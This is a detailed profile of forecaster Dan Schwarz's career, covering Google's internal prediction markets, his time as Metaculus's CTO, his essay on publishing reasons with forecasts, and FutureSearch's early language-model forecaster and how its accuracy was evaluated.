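# Dan Schwarz's career: Google, Metaculus and FutureSearch

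## Education, early jobs and the prediction market at Google

Dan Schwarz is a software engineer who has worked mostly on forecasting since 2020. He built Google's internal prediction market and was chief technology officer of the forecasting site Metaculus in 2022 and 2023. He then co-founded FutureSearch, which uses language models to estimate how likely future events are, and is its chief executive.

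In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. Suppose a contract pays 100 points if a company reopens its offices by 1 June, and it trades at 55. An employee who puts the chance at 70% expects to gain 15 points per contract, so she buys, which pushes the price up. A colleague who puts the chance at 40% sells, which pushes it down. The price at which buying and selling balance serves as the crowd's probability. In Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026), Schwarz traces the idea to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that prices combine scattered knowledge better than a central planner can.

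On a crowd-forecasting site such as Metaculus, people enter their probabilities and the site combines them, without any trading. Prediction markets and crowd-forecasting sites both need questions that someone can later settle, such as "Will the offices reopen by 1 June?" rather than "Will life return to normal?"

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and outcomes. If a market prices a hundred events at 70 and about seventy of them happen, it is well calibrated at that level. If only fifty happen, it was overconfident. A single event isn't enough to judge calibration, and a well-calibrated forecast can still be unhelpful. In a city where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help people tell which days will be wet. Superforecasters are people whose scored predictions have been among the most accurate in forecasting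 tournaments. The psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock studied them in contests sponsored by the US intelligence community, where some entrants repeatedly beat their peers.

### From Stanford to Waymo

The only full list of Schwarz's early jobs is *Daniel Schwarz*, an undated profile on the site of the Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with technological risks. According to the profile, he received a bachelor's degree from Stanford University in 2011 in Symbolic Systems, which combines computer science, philosophy, linguistics and psychology. That summer he was an intern at the Institute for the Future, a think tank in Palo Alto, where he designed an online game platform. He was then a trading associate at Cutler Group from January to July 2012, a software engineer at a company named Twist until some time in 2013, and a product quality engineer at the data-analysis company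 Palantir from July to October 2013.

He joined Google in March 2014 as a test engineer, moved to software engineering in tools and infrastructure, and rose to senior software engineer. In January 2019 he went to Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. He returned to Google a year later and stayed until October 2022.

Only part of this has a second source. FutureSearch's staff biographies and *Dan Schwarz*, a speaker's page from The AI Conference, both confirm the Stanford degree and the senior posts at Google and Waymo, but without dates. The FutureSearch biographies add that he worked in Google Search and, within Google Research, on Translate. The author's note under a 2026 interview by Collier, in *Behind the scenes*, gives his time at Google as 2014 to 2022, which fits Lifeboat's dates if the Waymo year counts as time inside the same corporate group. Lifeboat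 is the only source for the year of the degree, the internship and the three jobs before Google. Its profile links to his LinkedIn page and gives dates by month, as a CV would, so it is probably accurate, but it probably also repeats his own account.

Schwarz has given two dates for the start of his interest in forecasting. In another 2026 interview, The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here*, he said he got "turned onto prediction markets lurking on LessWrong forums in 2011". LessWrong is a discussion site about reasoning and AI. On his profile at Manifund, a site through which donors fund small projects, he wrote "I caught the forecasting bug in 2018". The dates could both be right, since he may have read about forecasting for seven years before taking it up. He also told Collier that he had been in the rationalist community, the circle around LessWrong, for almost 15 years. His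 first recorded attempt to use a prediction market at work came shortly after the later date. At Waymo in 2019, according to Lifeboat, he explored markets as a way to forecast safety metrics.

Schwarz learned of COVID-19 from Metaculus in February 2020 and cancelled a trip that, he wrote in Asterisk, would have left him stranded. Google had a prediction market again later that year.

### How Gleangen worked

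The market is called Gleangen. Schwarz and Taylor (2021) described its design in some detail in *Creating a prediction market on Google Cloud*, a post that is partly an advertisement, in which they invite other companies to discuss building such a platform on Google's servers. They credit "a group of Googlers" with the launch and a small team with building the platform in less than a year. The biographies that name Schwarz as the creator come from him, his company or organisations that have hosted him. Both accounts can be true, since he was the engineer and other people ran parts of the programme, including a colleague who later joined FutureSearch.

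Anyone at Google could write a question for the market. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, whose author had talked to people at the company, observed in December 2021 that this usually goes badly, because most people write questions that nobody can settle objectively. At Google, a team of moderators reviewed every question and amended it where necessary. Each question needed a deadline and either a yes-or-no condition or a measurable quantity. *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues, 2024) gives "Company X has a successful first quarter" as an example of a condition that is too vague, whereas a net profit in the first quarter can be checked. Without a deadline, a question about whether AI will reach some level can never resolve as "no", because it might still happen later.

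Employees then forecast a probability, a date or a number. They could click once to say that the answer was above or below the current consensus. To be more exact, they could enter a range and how confident they were about each end of it.

The software turned these forecasts into orders, using the probability as the price and the confidence as the volume. In the office contract, for example, an employee who enters a range of 70% to 80% is offering to buy at 70 or sell at 80. Another who enters 50% to 60% is offering to sell at 60. Because the first employee's buying price is higher than the second's selling price, the software matches them and writes a contract at, say, 60. If the offices reopen by 1 June, the buyer receives 100 points, a gain of 40; otherwise she loses her 60 points to the seller.

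After all such matches, a gap remained between the highest unmatched offer to buy and the lowest unmatched offer to sell. Gleangen displayed this gap as the consensus and updated it as people reacted to news. On one COVID-19 question, the consensus ranged from 10% to 90% over nine months.

Employees traded with play money. Successful forecasters earned badges, a place on a leaderboard, and the right to put more confidence behind later forecasts, which gave them more influence on the consensus. Schwarz told the history of the market in a 2024 essay in the magazine Asterisk, *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google*, and answered comments about it on the forum Hacker News under the name ddp26. He wrote there that some traders also won iPads and similar prizes, which even highly paid engineers valued. When two readers assumed that employees were betting real money, he confirmed that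 nobody could lose their own.

In his 2026 essay, which is otherwise sceptical of what public betting sites deliver, Schwarz recalled that Google's first market was full of entertaining questions to encourage people to join, and that he did the same. The hope was that people who came for the fun would stay to trade on duller, more useful questions. It is hard to tell how many did. A Hacker News commenter named eitally, who apparently had inside knowledge, described a few handfuls of people who were really into it and a vast majority who played casually.

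### Size and accuracy

Schwarz and Taylor counted over 175,000 predictions from over 10,000 employees by December 2021, after about a year of operation, or about 17 predictions per person. Lifeboat gives later, undated figures of over 15,000 users and over 1,000 monthly traders, which suggest that roughly one user in fifteen traded in a given month.

Lifeboat also says the market accurately predicted Google's workplace policies during the pandemic before the company enacted them. It cites no questions, prices or dates, and no published score supports the claim. Astral Codex Ten reports that the most popular use of Gleangen its author had heard of was employees trying to work out when they would have to come into the office.

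The evidence on accuracy in general is better. Schwarz and Taylor published a calibration chart for the first 200 probability questions. It compared the consensus, at points from six months to one week before each question was resolved, with the outcomes. They judged the market "fairly accurate". Astral Codex Ten could not tell from the chart's sparse labels whether the market was overconfident or underconfident, but thought it was visibly off in some direction and that traders with real money at stake would have corrected the error.

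The study by Pratt and colleagues offers an independent check, although its main subject is language models. It uses 692 settled questions from Gleangen on COVID-19, finance, the technology industry and miscellaneous topics. The researchers dropped five of the market's nine categories because they covered Google's internal affairs, on which a public model would have no information. They then asked PaLM 2, a Google language model with training data up to July 2022, for probabilities as of 1 August 2022 and compared them with the market's forecasts on that day.

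They scored both with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where an event counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and always forecasting 50% gives 0.25. On the 78 questions open that day in the first half of the data, the market scored 0.133. The model, with a plain prompt, scored 0.122, which looks better.

PaLM 2 tended to give low probabilities to whatever it was asked about, which helped its score because the answer to most of the questions turned out to be "no". When the researchers reworded each question to describe the opposite outcome, the model gave low probabilities to many of those too, so its two answers added up to well under 100%. Pratt and colleagues therefore scored the events that happened and those that didn't separately, and averaged the two scores. On that measure the market did best, with 0.175. The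 best of the prompts modelled on superforecasters' habits scored 0.186, and the plain prompt scored 0.196.

Judging from the published scores, about a quarter of the 78 events happened. A forecaster who knew that share in advance and answered 25% every time would have scored about 0.19. The market's score of 0.133 was better, so it had some success in distinguishing events that happened from those that didn't. However, it leaned towards "yes", with an average forecast of 33%. One day's prices on 78 questions are weak evidence of the market's accuracy, and because the study leaves out the internal categories, it doesn't measure how well Gleangen forecast Google's own projects.

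Sarah Pratt, Seth Blumberg, Pietro Kreitlon Carolino and Meredith Ringel Morris wrote this paper. Schwarz was not a co-author, although Lifeboat lists it next to his own articles. He is connected to it through the market that produced its data.

### Prophit, the earlier market

Gleangen was Google's second attempt at a prediction market. The first, Prophit, began as a "20% time project", a side project that Google let employees pursue in a fifth of their working hours. The main study of Prophit is Cowgill and Zitzewitz's *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2013). Bo Cowgill co-founded the market, so the study is partly an insider's account.

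Sources disagree about when the market ran. Schwarz and Taylor give 2005 to 2007, while Astral Codex Ten has it starting in 2007. The earlier start is more likely, because Cowgill and Zitzewitz cite, in slightly garbled form, a question about whether Apple would launch a computer with an Intel chip, which Apple did in January 2006. The end date of 2007 looks too early. Bloomberg (2008) described the market in the present tense that July, with 2,000 employees betting a currency called the Gooble on about 370 subjects, from Gmail's success to the quality of a new Star Wars film. According to a machine-written abstract of Schwarz's 2024 essay, Google abandoned the project in 2011, after the law and politics of online gambling had blocked a public launch. Astral Codex Ten says the market ended because the founders left and nobody knew what to do with it.

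Both markets used play money, had open entry and included frivolous questions to attract participants. *Google aggregates knowledge internally as well*, a blog post from IFTF, where Schwarz was later an intern, gives an early count for Prophit of more than a thousand employees bidding on 146 events. Prophit had closer ties to management than the other market did. Its core questions were about whether Google would meet its quarterly goals, such as a number of Gmail users or a launch date, and it covered over 60% of those goals. Its prices appeared on the company's intranet home page. Cowgill and Zitzewitz found the prices well calibrated overall, with an optimistic bias that had disappeared by the end of their sample as experienced traders bet against it.

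### Why good forecasts seldom changed decisions

Prophit changed at least one decision. Google had failed for six consecutive quarters to hire a certain senior executive, and bettors thought it very unlikely to succeed. At a company-wide meeting, another executive got a laugh by claiming to be "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing at this company", then announced that management had looked into the problem and made some hard choices. Google made the hire that quarter. Schwarz retells the story in his 2024 essay.

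Such cases were rare. The Google employees who spoke to Astral Codex Ten in 2021 saw no evidence that executives paid much attention to Gleangen. Schwarz largely agrees, though he had reason to claim otherwise, and in his essay he puts much of the blame on the choice of questions. Gleangen's questions included whether Google would build language models into Gmail by spring 2023 and how many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) its next LaMDA model would have. He came to think that executives would have wanted to know the same things about Microsoft's Outlook and the next GPT model.

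Office politics makes it hard to use forecasts about a company's own projects. If a prediction market gives a project a low probability of launching by a given date, that reflects badly on the manager responsible, and anyone who acts on the forecast has to confront that manager. Schwarz writes of the "moral mazes" managers face, and says that forecasts about competitors have almost none of these problems.

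Readers on Hacker News raised a related problem. In the story of the executive hire, the people who bet against the hire were right about the situation at the time, but lost because management listened to them. Traders who notice this will avoid questions that managers can influence, where warnings are most useful. Schwarz accepted that the story illustrated the problem and again recommended questions about competitors or regulators. One critic replied that Google's engineers have friends at rival firms and could conspire with them if the prize were large enough. Schwarz responded to worries about manipulation by saying that people who have studied corporate markets don't find evidence of it. Cowgill and Zitzewitz's findings partly support him. Members of a project's team and their friends made about 10% of the trades and leaned towards optimism, but other well-informed employees offset them.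 For a fuller critique of such markets, Schwarz pointed to an October 2021 report by Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland for Upstart, an AI lending company that was considering forecasting methods.

Secrecy was another obstacle. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, told the economist Tyler Cowen that the events the company most wanted probabilities for were too sensitive to put to a market. If employees trade on whether an acquisition will go through, everyone who sees the price becomes an insider under securities law. Varian found few questions that mattered to the company without revealing anything financially critical.

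Questions about competitors would seem to avoid the politics and most of the secrecy, which makes Schwarz's remedy attractive. But Gleangen already had many questions about the outside world. Of the 692 Gleangen questions that Pratt and colleagues used, 251 concerned the technology industry. Some of those may have been trivial or may never have reached the right people, but their number suggests that choosing better topics would not have been enough.

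In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, where he writes as dschwarz, Schwarz described how senior people respond when he shows them forecasts. Even when he has picked the questions for their relevance, they glance at the calibration chart at most once, nod, and ask how they are supposed to use it.

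## Chief technology officer of Metaculus, and his case for publishing reasons with forecasts

In October 2022 Schwarz left Google for Metaculus, a public crowd-forecasting site that the physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin started in the mid-2010s.

### How Metaculus works

Any registered user can propose a question. Moderators pick the best proposals and edit them until readers could agree, both before and after the event, on what counts as a "yes". Metaculus gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a bad question, and the country's score in a named freedom report for 2050 as an example of a good one. Staff try not to change the terms once forecasting has begun. Only administrators can settle a question.

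Metaculus's administrators sometimes can't settle a question as "yes" or "no". One question was whether at least 100 Russian troops would enter Kyiv before the end of 2022. That many probably did in February, but there was no clear evidence. If the administrators had left the question open for a clearer case, the only possible results would have been "yes" and "ambiguous", and everyone would have had a reason to forecast "yes" with great confidence. They settled it as ambiguous, so nobody received a score. In April 2023, during Schwarz's time there, Metaculus added a separate result, "annulled", for cases where the facts are clear but the question is not. For example, a question about when a fusion reactor would reach "ignition" didn't define the word.

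Forecasters on Metaculus set a probability with a slider and can change it until the question closes. The community prediction is the median of everyone's latest forecasts, with more weight given to recent ones. An example in the site's FAQ ignores the weighting. Alex starts at 80% and Bailey at 60%, so the community prediction is 70%. The next day Cedar joins at 20%, and the median drops to Bailey's 60%. A plain average would have fallen to 53%, because outliers affect it more than the median. When Bailey withdraws two days later, the community prediction drops to 50%.

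In a market, a trader who feels sure can bet more money and move the price further. On Metaculus, each person has one forecast, however sure they are, and stakes nothing on it. People take part for places on leaderboards, cash prizes in tournaments and the satisfaction of being right.

Without money at stake, the scoring has to reward honesty. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a simple rule under which a forecaster's score is the probability she gave to what happened. Suppose she believes an event is 70% likely. If she says so, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.58. If she says 100%, it is 0.7, so she expects to score higher by exaggerating. Metaculus uses a "proper" rule, under which she expects the best score when she states what she believes.

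For questions settled in 2021, the community prediction had a Brier score of 0.108. Metaculus also calculated an aggregate that weighted and adjusted each forecaster individually, but its score was hardly better, at 0.107, and the site retired it in November 2024. Both scores are better than Gleangen's, but the questions were different and may have been easier. Contests in which everyone answers the same questions are a better test. According to Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*, the community prediction did better than 99.5% of entrants in Astral Codex Ten's 2023 forecasting contest and 97.7% in 2024.

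### Ten months as chief technology officer

Metaculus was expanding when Schwarz arrived. Good Ventures' *Metaculus — Platform Development* (2022) records a $5.5 million grant in May 2022 to improve the site, recommended by Open Philanthropy, a funder with a large programme on catastrophic risks. On 10 July, a staff member posting as christian (2022) advertised several senior posts in *Metaculus is seeking experienced leaders, researchers & operators for high-impact roles*, including one for a chief technology officer with management experience to help guide the technology team.

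In September the chief executive, Gaia Dempsey (2022), announced a separate AI forecasting team led by Lawrence Phillips, who later co-founded FutureSearch with Schwarz. Around the same time, Metaculus became a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to stated public benefits as well as profit.

Schwarz introduced himself on the Effective Altruism Forum on 7 November as "the new CTO of Metaculus". He said the July advertisement was part of how he got the job. His post advertised jobs for full-stack and frontend engineers, including, for the first time, junior ones. He told applicants that the next few hires would greatly influence long-term strategy, and that the site had just reached a million forecasts. In her letter on the year, Dempsey gave the total as over a million forecasts on more than 7,000 questions.

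According to the Lifeboat Foundation profile, Schwarz held the job from October 2022 to August 2023 and hired and managed the engineering team. His own post supports the claim that he hired engineers, and Dempsey's letter confirms that Metaculus built up an engineering team in this period, with some people due to start in early 2023. The profile also says the site has hundreds of thousands of forecasters, but Metaculus says it keeps score for thousands.

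It is harder to say which parts of the product were his. Dempsey wrote that Metaculus rewrote nearly its whole application in 2022, but Schwarz was there for only the last three months of that year. After he left, Metaculus rewrote the site again so that it could release the code publicly, explaining that the existing codebase was old, so little of his team's code may be left. Open Philanthropy continued its support while he was there. Good Ventures' *Metaculus — Platform Development (2023)* (2023) lists a further $3 million in April 2023.

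In comments from the time, posted as dschwarz, he promoted a hackathon for which Metaculus opened its database of individual forecasts to outside researchers for the first time. He hoped someone would study how quickly predictions go out of date, which he didn't think anyone knew. He also pointed organisers of a student contest to the site's beginner tournaments, in which every question resolved within a week. By his own account, he hosted "Forecast Fridays", where leading forecasters worked through a question in front of an audience, and put together a page of 50 key forecasts about AI.

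### Linking forecasts together

Schwarz told The Transcript Desk in 2026 that "the dream, the holy grail" when he was chief technology officer of Metaculus was to link the site's forecasts in a causal graph. Each question would be a point, with arrows showing which events affect others. News about one question could then update the forecasts on all the questions that depend on it.

Metaculus took a first step toward publishing reasons with forecasts during his tenure. In February 2023, *Metaculus Introduces New 'Conditional Pair' Forecast Questions for Making Conditional Predictions* (christian, 2023) described a format that joins two existing questions. One pair asked whether the market value of Alphabet, Google's parent, would fall below $1 trillion if Microsoft's search engine Bing reached 5% of the market, and whether it would if Bing didn't. Forecasters gave a 56% chance in the first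 case and 44% in the second. If Bing had a 10% chance of reaching 5%, the overall chance of Alphabet's fall would be 0.1 × 56 + 0.9 × 44, or about 45%. Two people could agree on that 45% but disagree about how much Bing mattered, and their answers to the pair would show the disagreement.

A pair is still much less informative than a causal graph. The gap between 56% and 44% doesn't show that Bing's success would cause Alphabet's fall, since something else, such as an antitrust ruling, might cause both. Half of every pair also goes unscored, because once Bing either reaches 5% or fails to, Metaculus annuls the forecast for the other case. No published evidence shows that Schwarz designed the feature, although his engineers presumably worked on it.

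Metaculus has gone further since he left. In August 2025 it introduced question links, an experimental feature that lets users connect related questions. In *Announcing the Question Links Contest for Metaculus's Spring Cup, $5k Prize Pool*, Hickman (2026) set up a contest to test whether the links improve forecasts. Each participant who made links got a bot that used them, and prizes depended on how far that bot outscored an otherwise identical one without links. Hickman warned that the results would be noisy. Metaculus' *Introducing Radiant, a networked forecasting tool for strategic decision-makers* describes a separate prototype that lets planners draw maps of forecasts and uses AI to suggest connections they have missed.

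Schwarz said in the 2026 interview that he didn't find the models on the site amazing, and that nobody had yet made a really good one. He still believes in the approach and thinks AI makes it practical. It is still unclear whether AI is good at the conditional forecasts that such a graph needs. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists this first among the remaining challenges.

### The essay on missing rationales

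In April 2024, eight months after leaving Metaculus, Schwarz published an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum called *The Rationale-Shaped Hole At The Heart Of Forecasting*. A rationale is the set of facts, reasons and models that a forecaster gives in support of a probability. Schwarz thinks the rationale is often worth more than the probability, and that current forecasting practice discards most of it. He had a commercial interest in saying so, since the essay ends by presenting FutureSearch as a system built around rationales. But Metaculus had already recognised the problem by 2021, when it began publishing essays with forecasts in them because a number alone may not give decision-makers what they need.

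One of his examples is a report by the forecasting company Good Judgment, which asked 50 superforecasters about the origins of COVID-19. According to Schwarz, the report said they had used base rates (how often similar things have happened before), scientific evidence and the views of intelligence agencies, but didn't specify any of them. Ten of the 50 ended up disagreeing with the majority.

The best forecasters he has talked to often use simple but clever models. For a bill in Congress, they estimate its chance of getting through each committee and vote. Suppose there are three stages, with chances of 60%, 50% and 40% if the bill gets that far, which multiply to 12%. A reader who sees the three estimates can adjust them instead of just accepting or rejecting the 12%. If she knows that the first committee's chair has just come out in favour, she might raise 60% to 90% and arrive at 18%.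 She can also see that the last vote is the biggest obstacle.

Schwarz blames tournaments for much of the loss. They need at least 30 questions to tell skilled forecasters from lucky ones, so nobody can spend long on any one question. He once spent half a day forecasting how the Supreme Court would rule in a free-speech case, a question he considered easy. He modelled the effects of the justices' ideology, the swing justices' concern for consequences and the rulings of lower courts, and felt his forecast improving hour after hour. At that rate, a tournament of 40 questions would take 20 working days. Contestants do better by getting roughly the right answer to every question and moving on. Some Forecast Friday speakers told him they had spent longer preparing their talks than they spent on a typical question in a tournament with big prizes.

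Crowds cause a different problem, because a site can combine a thousand probabilities into a median but has no similar way to combine a thousand arguments. Readers therefore get a good forecast with comments of mixed quality below it. Schwarz compares this to publishing an unresolved debate. He would prefer adversarial collaborations, in which people who disagree write a joint summary of the evidence. His model is a 2019 contest run by Scott Alexander, the author of Astral Codex Ten, in which four of eight pairs reached a shared conclusion. The other four, whose subjects included abortion and gene editing, did not, so the method is far from dependable.

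### Forecasts of advanced AI

Schwarz concentrates on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can, because he thinks forecasts about it are important but poor. He reports a Brier score of 0.182 for Metaculus's questions on AI, against 0.11 for the whole site and 0.25 for chance. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy also found that the AI forecasts were better than chance but worse than the site's average, and that forecasters had underestimated progress on AI benchmarks.

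The Forecasting Research Institute had brought together people who were worried about AI and superforecasters who weren't. After 80 hours, the sceptics had raised their estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe from AI from 0.1% to 0.12%. Schwarz guesses that they were right to find the other side's arguments weak. But he says they had no models of their own to support such a low figure, and that tournaments couldn't have taught them to tell 0.1% from 1%, or one event in a thousand from ten. The participants also had little time for research, since they averaged 55 hours on 38 questions, or less than an hour and a half per question.

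He offers a better example, an estimate by the forecaster Nuño Sempere, who looked at how often past technologies had caused sudden breaks with earlier trends. Sempere put the chance that AI would do so at 30%, and the rate if it did at perhaps 2% a year. Multiplying these gives 0.6% for the first year. Anyone who thinks 30% is too low can double it and get 1.2%, or dispute the entries in the list of technologies. Schwarz expects that he and Sempere would nearly agree if they talked it through.

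The numbers in such a model can still be guesses, and arithmetic can make them look more reliable than they are. Schwarz quotes Molly Hickman, who later ran the contest on question links, warning about this, although she also thinks building a model is almost always worth the effort. He made a similar point in a comment on someone else's proposal to have forecasters submit mathematical functions. Suppose he expects life expectancy to follow its recent trend until about 2030, when a cure for cancer adds three years in rich countries and, two years later, a year and a half in poor ones. He thought that sentence described his view better than a function would.

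### Objections and replies

Several readers, including Eli Lifland, a forecaster who had reviewed a draft, thought the essay stretched the word "forecasting" to cover all research. Schwarz agreed that putting a number at the end of a research project doesn't make it a forecast, and said he was still working out where research ends and forecasting begins. He considers forecasting central to research in geopolitics, but thinks that in AI the two may be different jobs for different people. He still thought forecasting should move closer to research in every field.

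A commenter who worked on a grant programme for forecasting suggested asking whether the reasoning is tightly linked to the number. When asked about some long reports on AI risk that end in probabilities, the commenter leaned towards excluding most of them because little of the work had gone into quantifying uncertainty.

The grantmaker also objected that rationales take a lot of work to produce and that numbers alone are often useful. People rely on weather forecasts without knowing how meteorologists make them. They can also use numbers to notice a shift in opinion, or to find out that they disagree with someone and ought to compare reasons. Schwarz replied that many such numbers satisfy curiosity more than they help anyone decide. He argued that most people prepare for either election result whatever the odds, and that a campaign choosing where to advertise needs a model of how voters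 behave. He conceded that detecting shifts was probably the best argument for numbers alone, since many people had been struck by how far Metaculus's AGI forecasts had moved. His answer about elections doesn't address weather forecasts, which people can act on without a rationale, such as by taking an umbrella when the chance of rain is 80%.

A FutureSearch employee also argued that reasons matter even to readers who want only the number. Suppose two advisers each say 70%. If both rely on the same report, 70% may be the best estimate. If they have independent evidence and the starting odds were even, each adviser's evidence favours the event by 7 to 3, and the combined odds are 49 to 9, or about 84%. The median is 70% in both cases, so readers need to know the advisers' reasons to tell which answer is right.

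The grantmaker's last worry was that decision-makers ask for reasons because they don't trust the forecasts. If AI wrote the reasons, they might complain about hallucinations instead of made-up numbers. Schwarz agreed that distrust was part of it, but the senior people he had dealt with showed so little interest in calibration charts that better evidence of accuracy probably would not have satisfied them. He also pointed out that Google DeepMind had hired forecasters from the Swift Centre, a forecasting group, even though it already had Metaculus forecasts on the same topics and a large internal prediction market. He took this as a sign that it wanted reasons, though it may also have wanted answers to more specific questions than either source offered.

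## Founding FutureSearch: people, money and the first AI forecaster

Schwarz left Metaculus in August 2023 and, according to his Lifeboat Foundation profile, co-founded a company the same month with Lawrence Phillips, who had led Metaculus's AI team. The company's legal name is Varuna AI, Inc., and his Manifund profile describes him as "co-founder of Varuna, an AI forecaster". By February 2024 the company was using the name FutureSearch.

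In a 2026 interview on *AI in the AM*, Schwarz said the company's founding premise was that AI would eventually forecast better than people. In 2023 that was a bet on models that didn't exist yet. Software could also research 40 tournament questions at once, whereas a person can't spend days on each, a problem Schwarz later described in his essay on rationales.

### How the first forecaster worked

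The first version ran on Anthropic's language model Claude 2, and later ones on OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. FutureSearch's early software used prompt chaining, which meant it sent the model prompts in a fixed order, pasting each answer into the next prompt until it had a probability. Present-day AI agents instead decide what to look up next based on what they have just found. Schwarz said the company's research agents were for a while just "for" loops, code that repeats the same steps for each item on a list.

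Scott Alexander tried the forecaster early in 2024 and described its prompts, which imitated a method common among superforecasters, in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 2/19/24* (2024). The software first prompted the model for a reference class (a set of past cases similar to the one in question) and then for the base rate in that class. It then prompted the model for the most important recent news, whether that news made the event more or less likely than the base rate, and finally a probability.

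For example, when the war in Ukraine had lasted two years, the reference class for a ceasefire within the next year might be all wars of the past century that had lasted at least that long. If 30 of 100 such wars had a ceasefire in their third year, the base rate is 30%. A lack of promising peace talks might lower the forecast to 25%.

Alexander asked the forecaster four questions and found three of the answers plausible. It gave Nikki Haley a 10% chance of winning the 2028 US presidential election, Israel a 1% chance of launching airstrikes on Pakistan within a year, and an AI a 25% chance of finishing in the top three at the Math Olympiad within three years. Its fourth answer was a 35% chance that Próspera, a special economic zone in Honduras, would have 10,000 residents by the start of 2026. Alexander would have put the chance at about 5%.

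The forecaster described Próspera correctly and identified its legal dispute with Honduras as the main threat to its growth. It also calculated several base rates and weighted them by relevance. According to one, 55% of zones with significant foreign investment reached 10,000 people after seven years. But it never looked for Próspera's current population, which Alexander would have checked first and guessed was about 400. A FutureSearch representative agreed that this was a failure, but pointed out that the forecaster did better when asked how many residents there would be. It estimated 600, with an 80% chance of between 100 and 2,000. A range like that normally leaves about a 10% chance of more than 2,000 residents and a smaller chance of 10,000, which contradicts the 35% chance the forecaster gave for reaching 10,000.

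Alexander also doubted the reasoning behind the Haley forecast. The software had tried to get a base rate from her record and found that she had won 71% of her elections, mostly in South Carolina. It then seemed to treat news about her losing 2024 campaign as if it were about 2028. He couldn't tell whether the 10% was a coincidence or whether the software had tried many approaches and thrown out the useless ones.

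These mistakes fit a lesson Schwarz says the team was learning at the time, that bad forecasts come mainly from bad information about the present. The team kept putting more computing into web research on subjects such as the war in Ukraine, but kept getting stuck at that stage. An expert could see from the output that the facts were wrong, and good reasoning afterwards couldn't fix that. A forecaster that doesn't know a bill has already passed two of its three votes may multiply the chances of passing each one, 60%, 50% and 40%, to get 12%, when the answer is 40%. Schwarz now estimates that over 80% of forecasting work is research and reasoning about things people can already verify. This led the company to study how well AI does research in general before expecting much from the forecasts.

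Alexander wrote in his post that the early forecaster's method didn't sound to him like it would work, but that its forecasts seemed "pretty impressive" overall. He thought it possible that the system beat most human forecasters, as the company said. In 2026, Schwarz recalled a less favorable reaction, saying that Alexander "wasn't super impressed."

### The trial on Manifold

In January 2024 FutureSearch entered its forecaster in the "Humans v Bots Battle 2024" on Manifold, a prediction market where people bet a play currency called mana. The contest had prizes of 250,000 mana, or about $2,500. FutureSearch seems to have organised it, since the company's account clarified the terms of one question and users expected its founder to settle others. The company told Alexander that one aim was to double the number of yes-or-no questions on which it could test itself, from 55.

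Bots in the contest, not all of them FutureSearch's, usually staked 5 mana at a time. On Manifold's *Will Russia conduct a nuclear test in 2024?*, bots placed 22 bets on "yes". Their probabilities ranged from 10% to 40% and averaged 24%, while the market stood at 7% or 8%. At a price of 7%, 5 mana buys about 71 shares that pay 1 mana each if the event happens. At a 24% probability, those shares have an expected value of about 17 mana, so the bet looked profitable. Russia didn't conduct a test, and the shares became worthless.

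The bots did better on Manifold's *Will the BRICS countries announce a university-ranking system at their summit*. In two bets, they estimated the probability at 75% and 80% when the market price was 34%, and the answer was "yes". On Manifold's *Will democracy around the world continue to decline in 2024*, their estimates ranged from 65% to 85%, while the market price was between 71% and 76%. Some bets therefore cancelled out others, and the bots added little to the market's forecast.

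In February 2024, according to Astral Codex Ten, all the leading bots were making small profits. A bot called GPT was ahead of Nermit, which was based on FutureSearch. Later in the contest, users on Manifold asked whether the bots had stopped trading, and one wrote that he had contacted the founder about settling questions but got no response.

The company has described the result in different ways. In a press release, FutureSearch (2025) claimed that in 2024 its AI forecaster, working on its own, won more than it lost betting against people on major geopolitical questions, and that nobody had shown this before. In Asterisk (2026), Schwarz wrote that FutureSearch was the first to deploy AIs in a play-money prediction market, and that it "outperformed most human traders". Neither account gives the number of questions, the size of the returns or the group of traders in the comparison.

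The broader claim to be first is doubtful, because a rival AI bot was competing in the same contest and was winning a month later. The claim to have outperformed most traders could well be true, but it wouldn't mean much. Traders on a play-money site win largely at one another's expense, so a few big winners can leave most people with losses, and a small profit then beats the majority. It would be harder to show that the AI's probabilities were better than the market's prices, because the best traders influence those prices more than typical traders do.

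### A test against the crowd

FutureSearch also published an accuracy chart, from which it claimed to match a forecaster at the 98th percentile. It scored the AI on 55 questions without waiting for their outcomes, treating a large crowd's current forecast for each question as exactly right.

If the crowd gives an event a 70% chance, this method gives the AI the average Brier score it would get if the event happened seven times in ten. A forecast of 60% would score 0.22, and a forecast of 70% would score 0.21, the best possible. FutureSearch then compared the AI's score with the average score of Metaculus users on past questions with about the same community prediction.

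No AI can beat the crowd on such a test, and one that found the crowd's forecast online and copied it would get the top score. The company called its results very preliminary and explained the method to Alexander's readers. The following month, Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/11/24* (2024) called the methodology "slightly suspicious" and said it was unclear whether FutureSearch was any better than two academic systems that had just appeared.

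A team at Berkeley under Halawi had built a system like FutureSearch's. It gave a version of GPT-4 access to news searches, trained it on examples of its own more successful reasoning, and averaged several answers. In a study of 3,672 questions, it came close to the accuracy of the human crowd. Tetlock and his colleagues used a much simpler method. They put 31 questions to twelve ordinary language models and took the median answer, which had an average Brier score of 0.20, against 0.19 for a human crowd. The sample was far too small to show that the simple method was as good, but the result gave reason to wonder how much an elaborate chain of prompts added.

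The Berkeley team's system got only very slightly worse when the team replaced GPT-4 with the older GPT-3.5. This result was more awkward for FutureSearch's founding premise, because it suggested that better models might bring only small improvements in forecasting. Alexander still thought that AIs might equal or exceed the best human forecasters within a few years. By 2026 he was much more confident, as the title of Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* shows.

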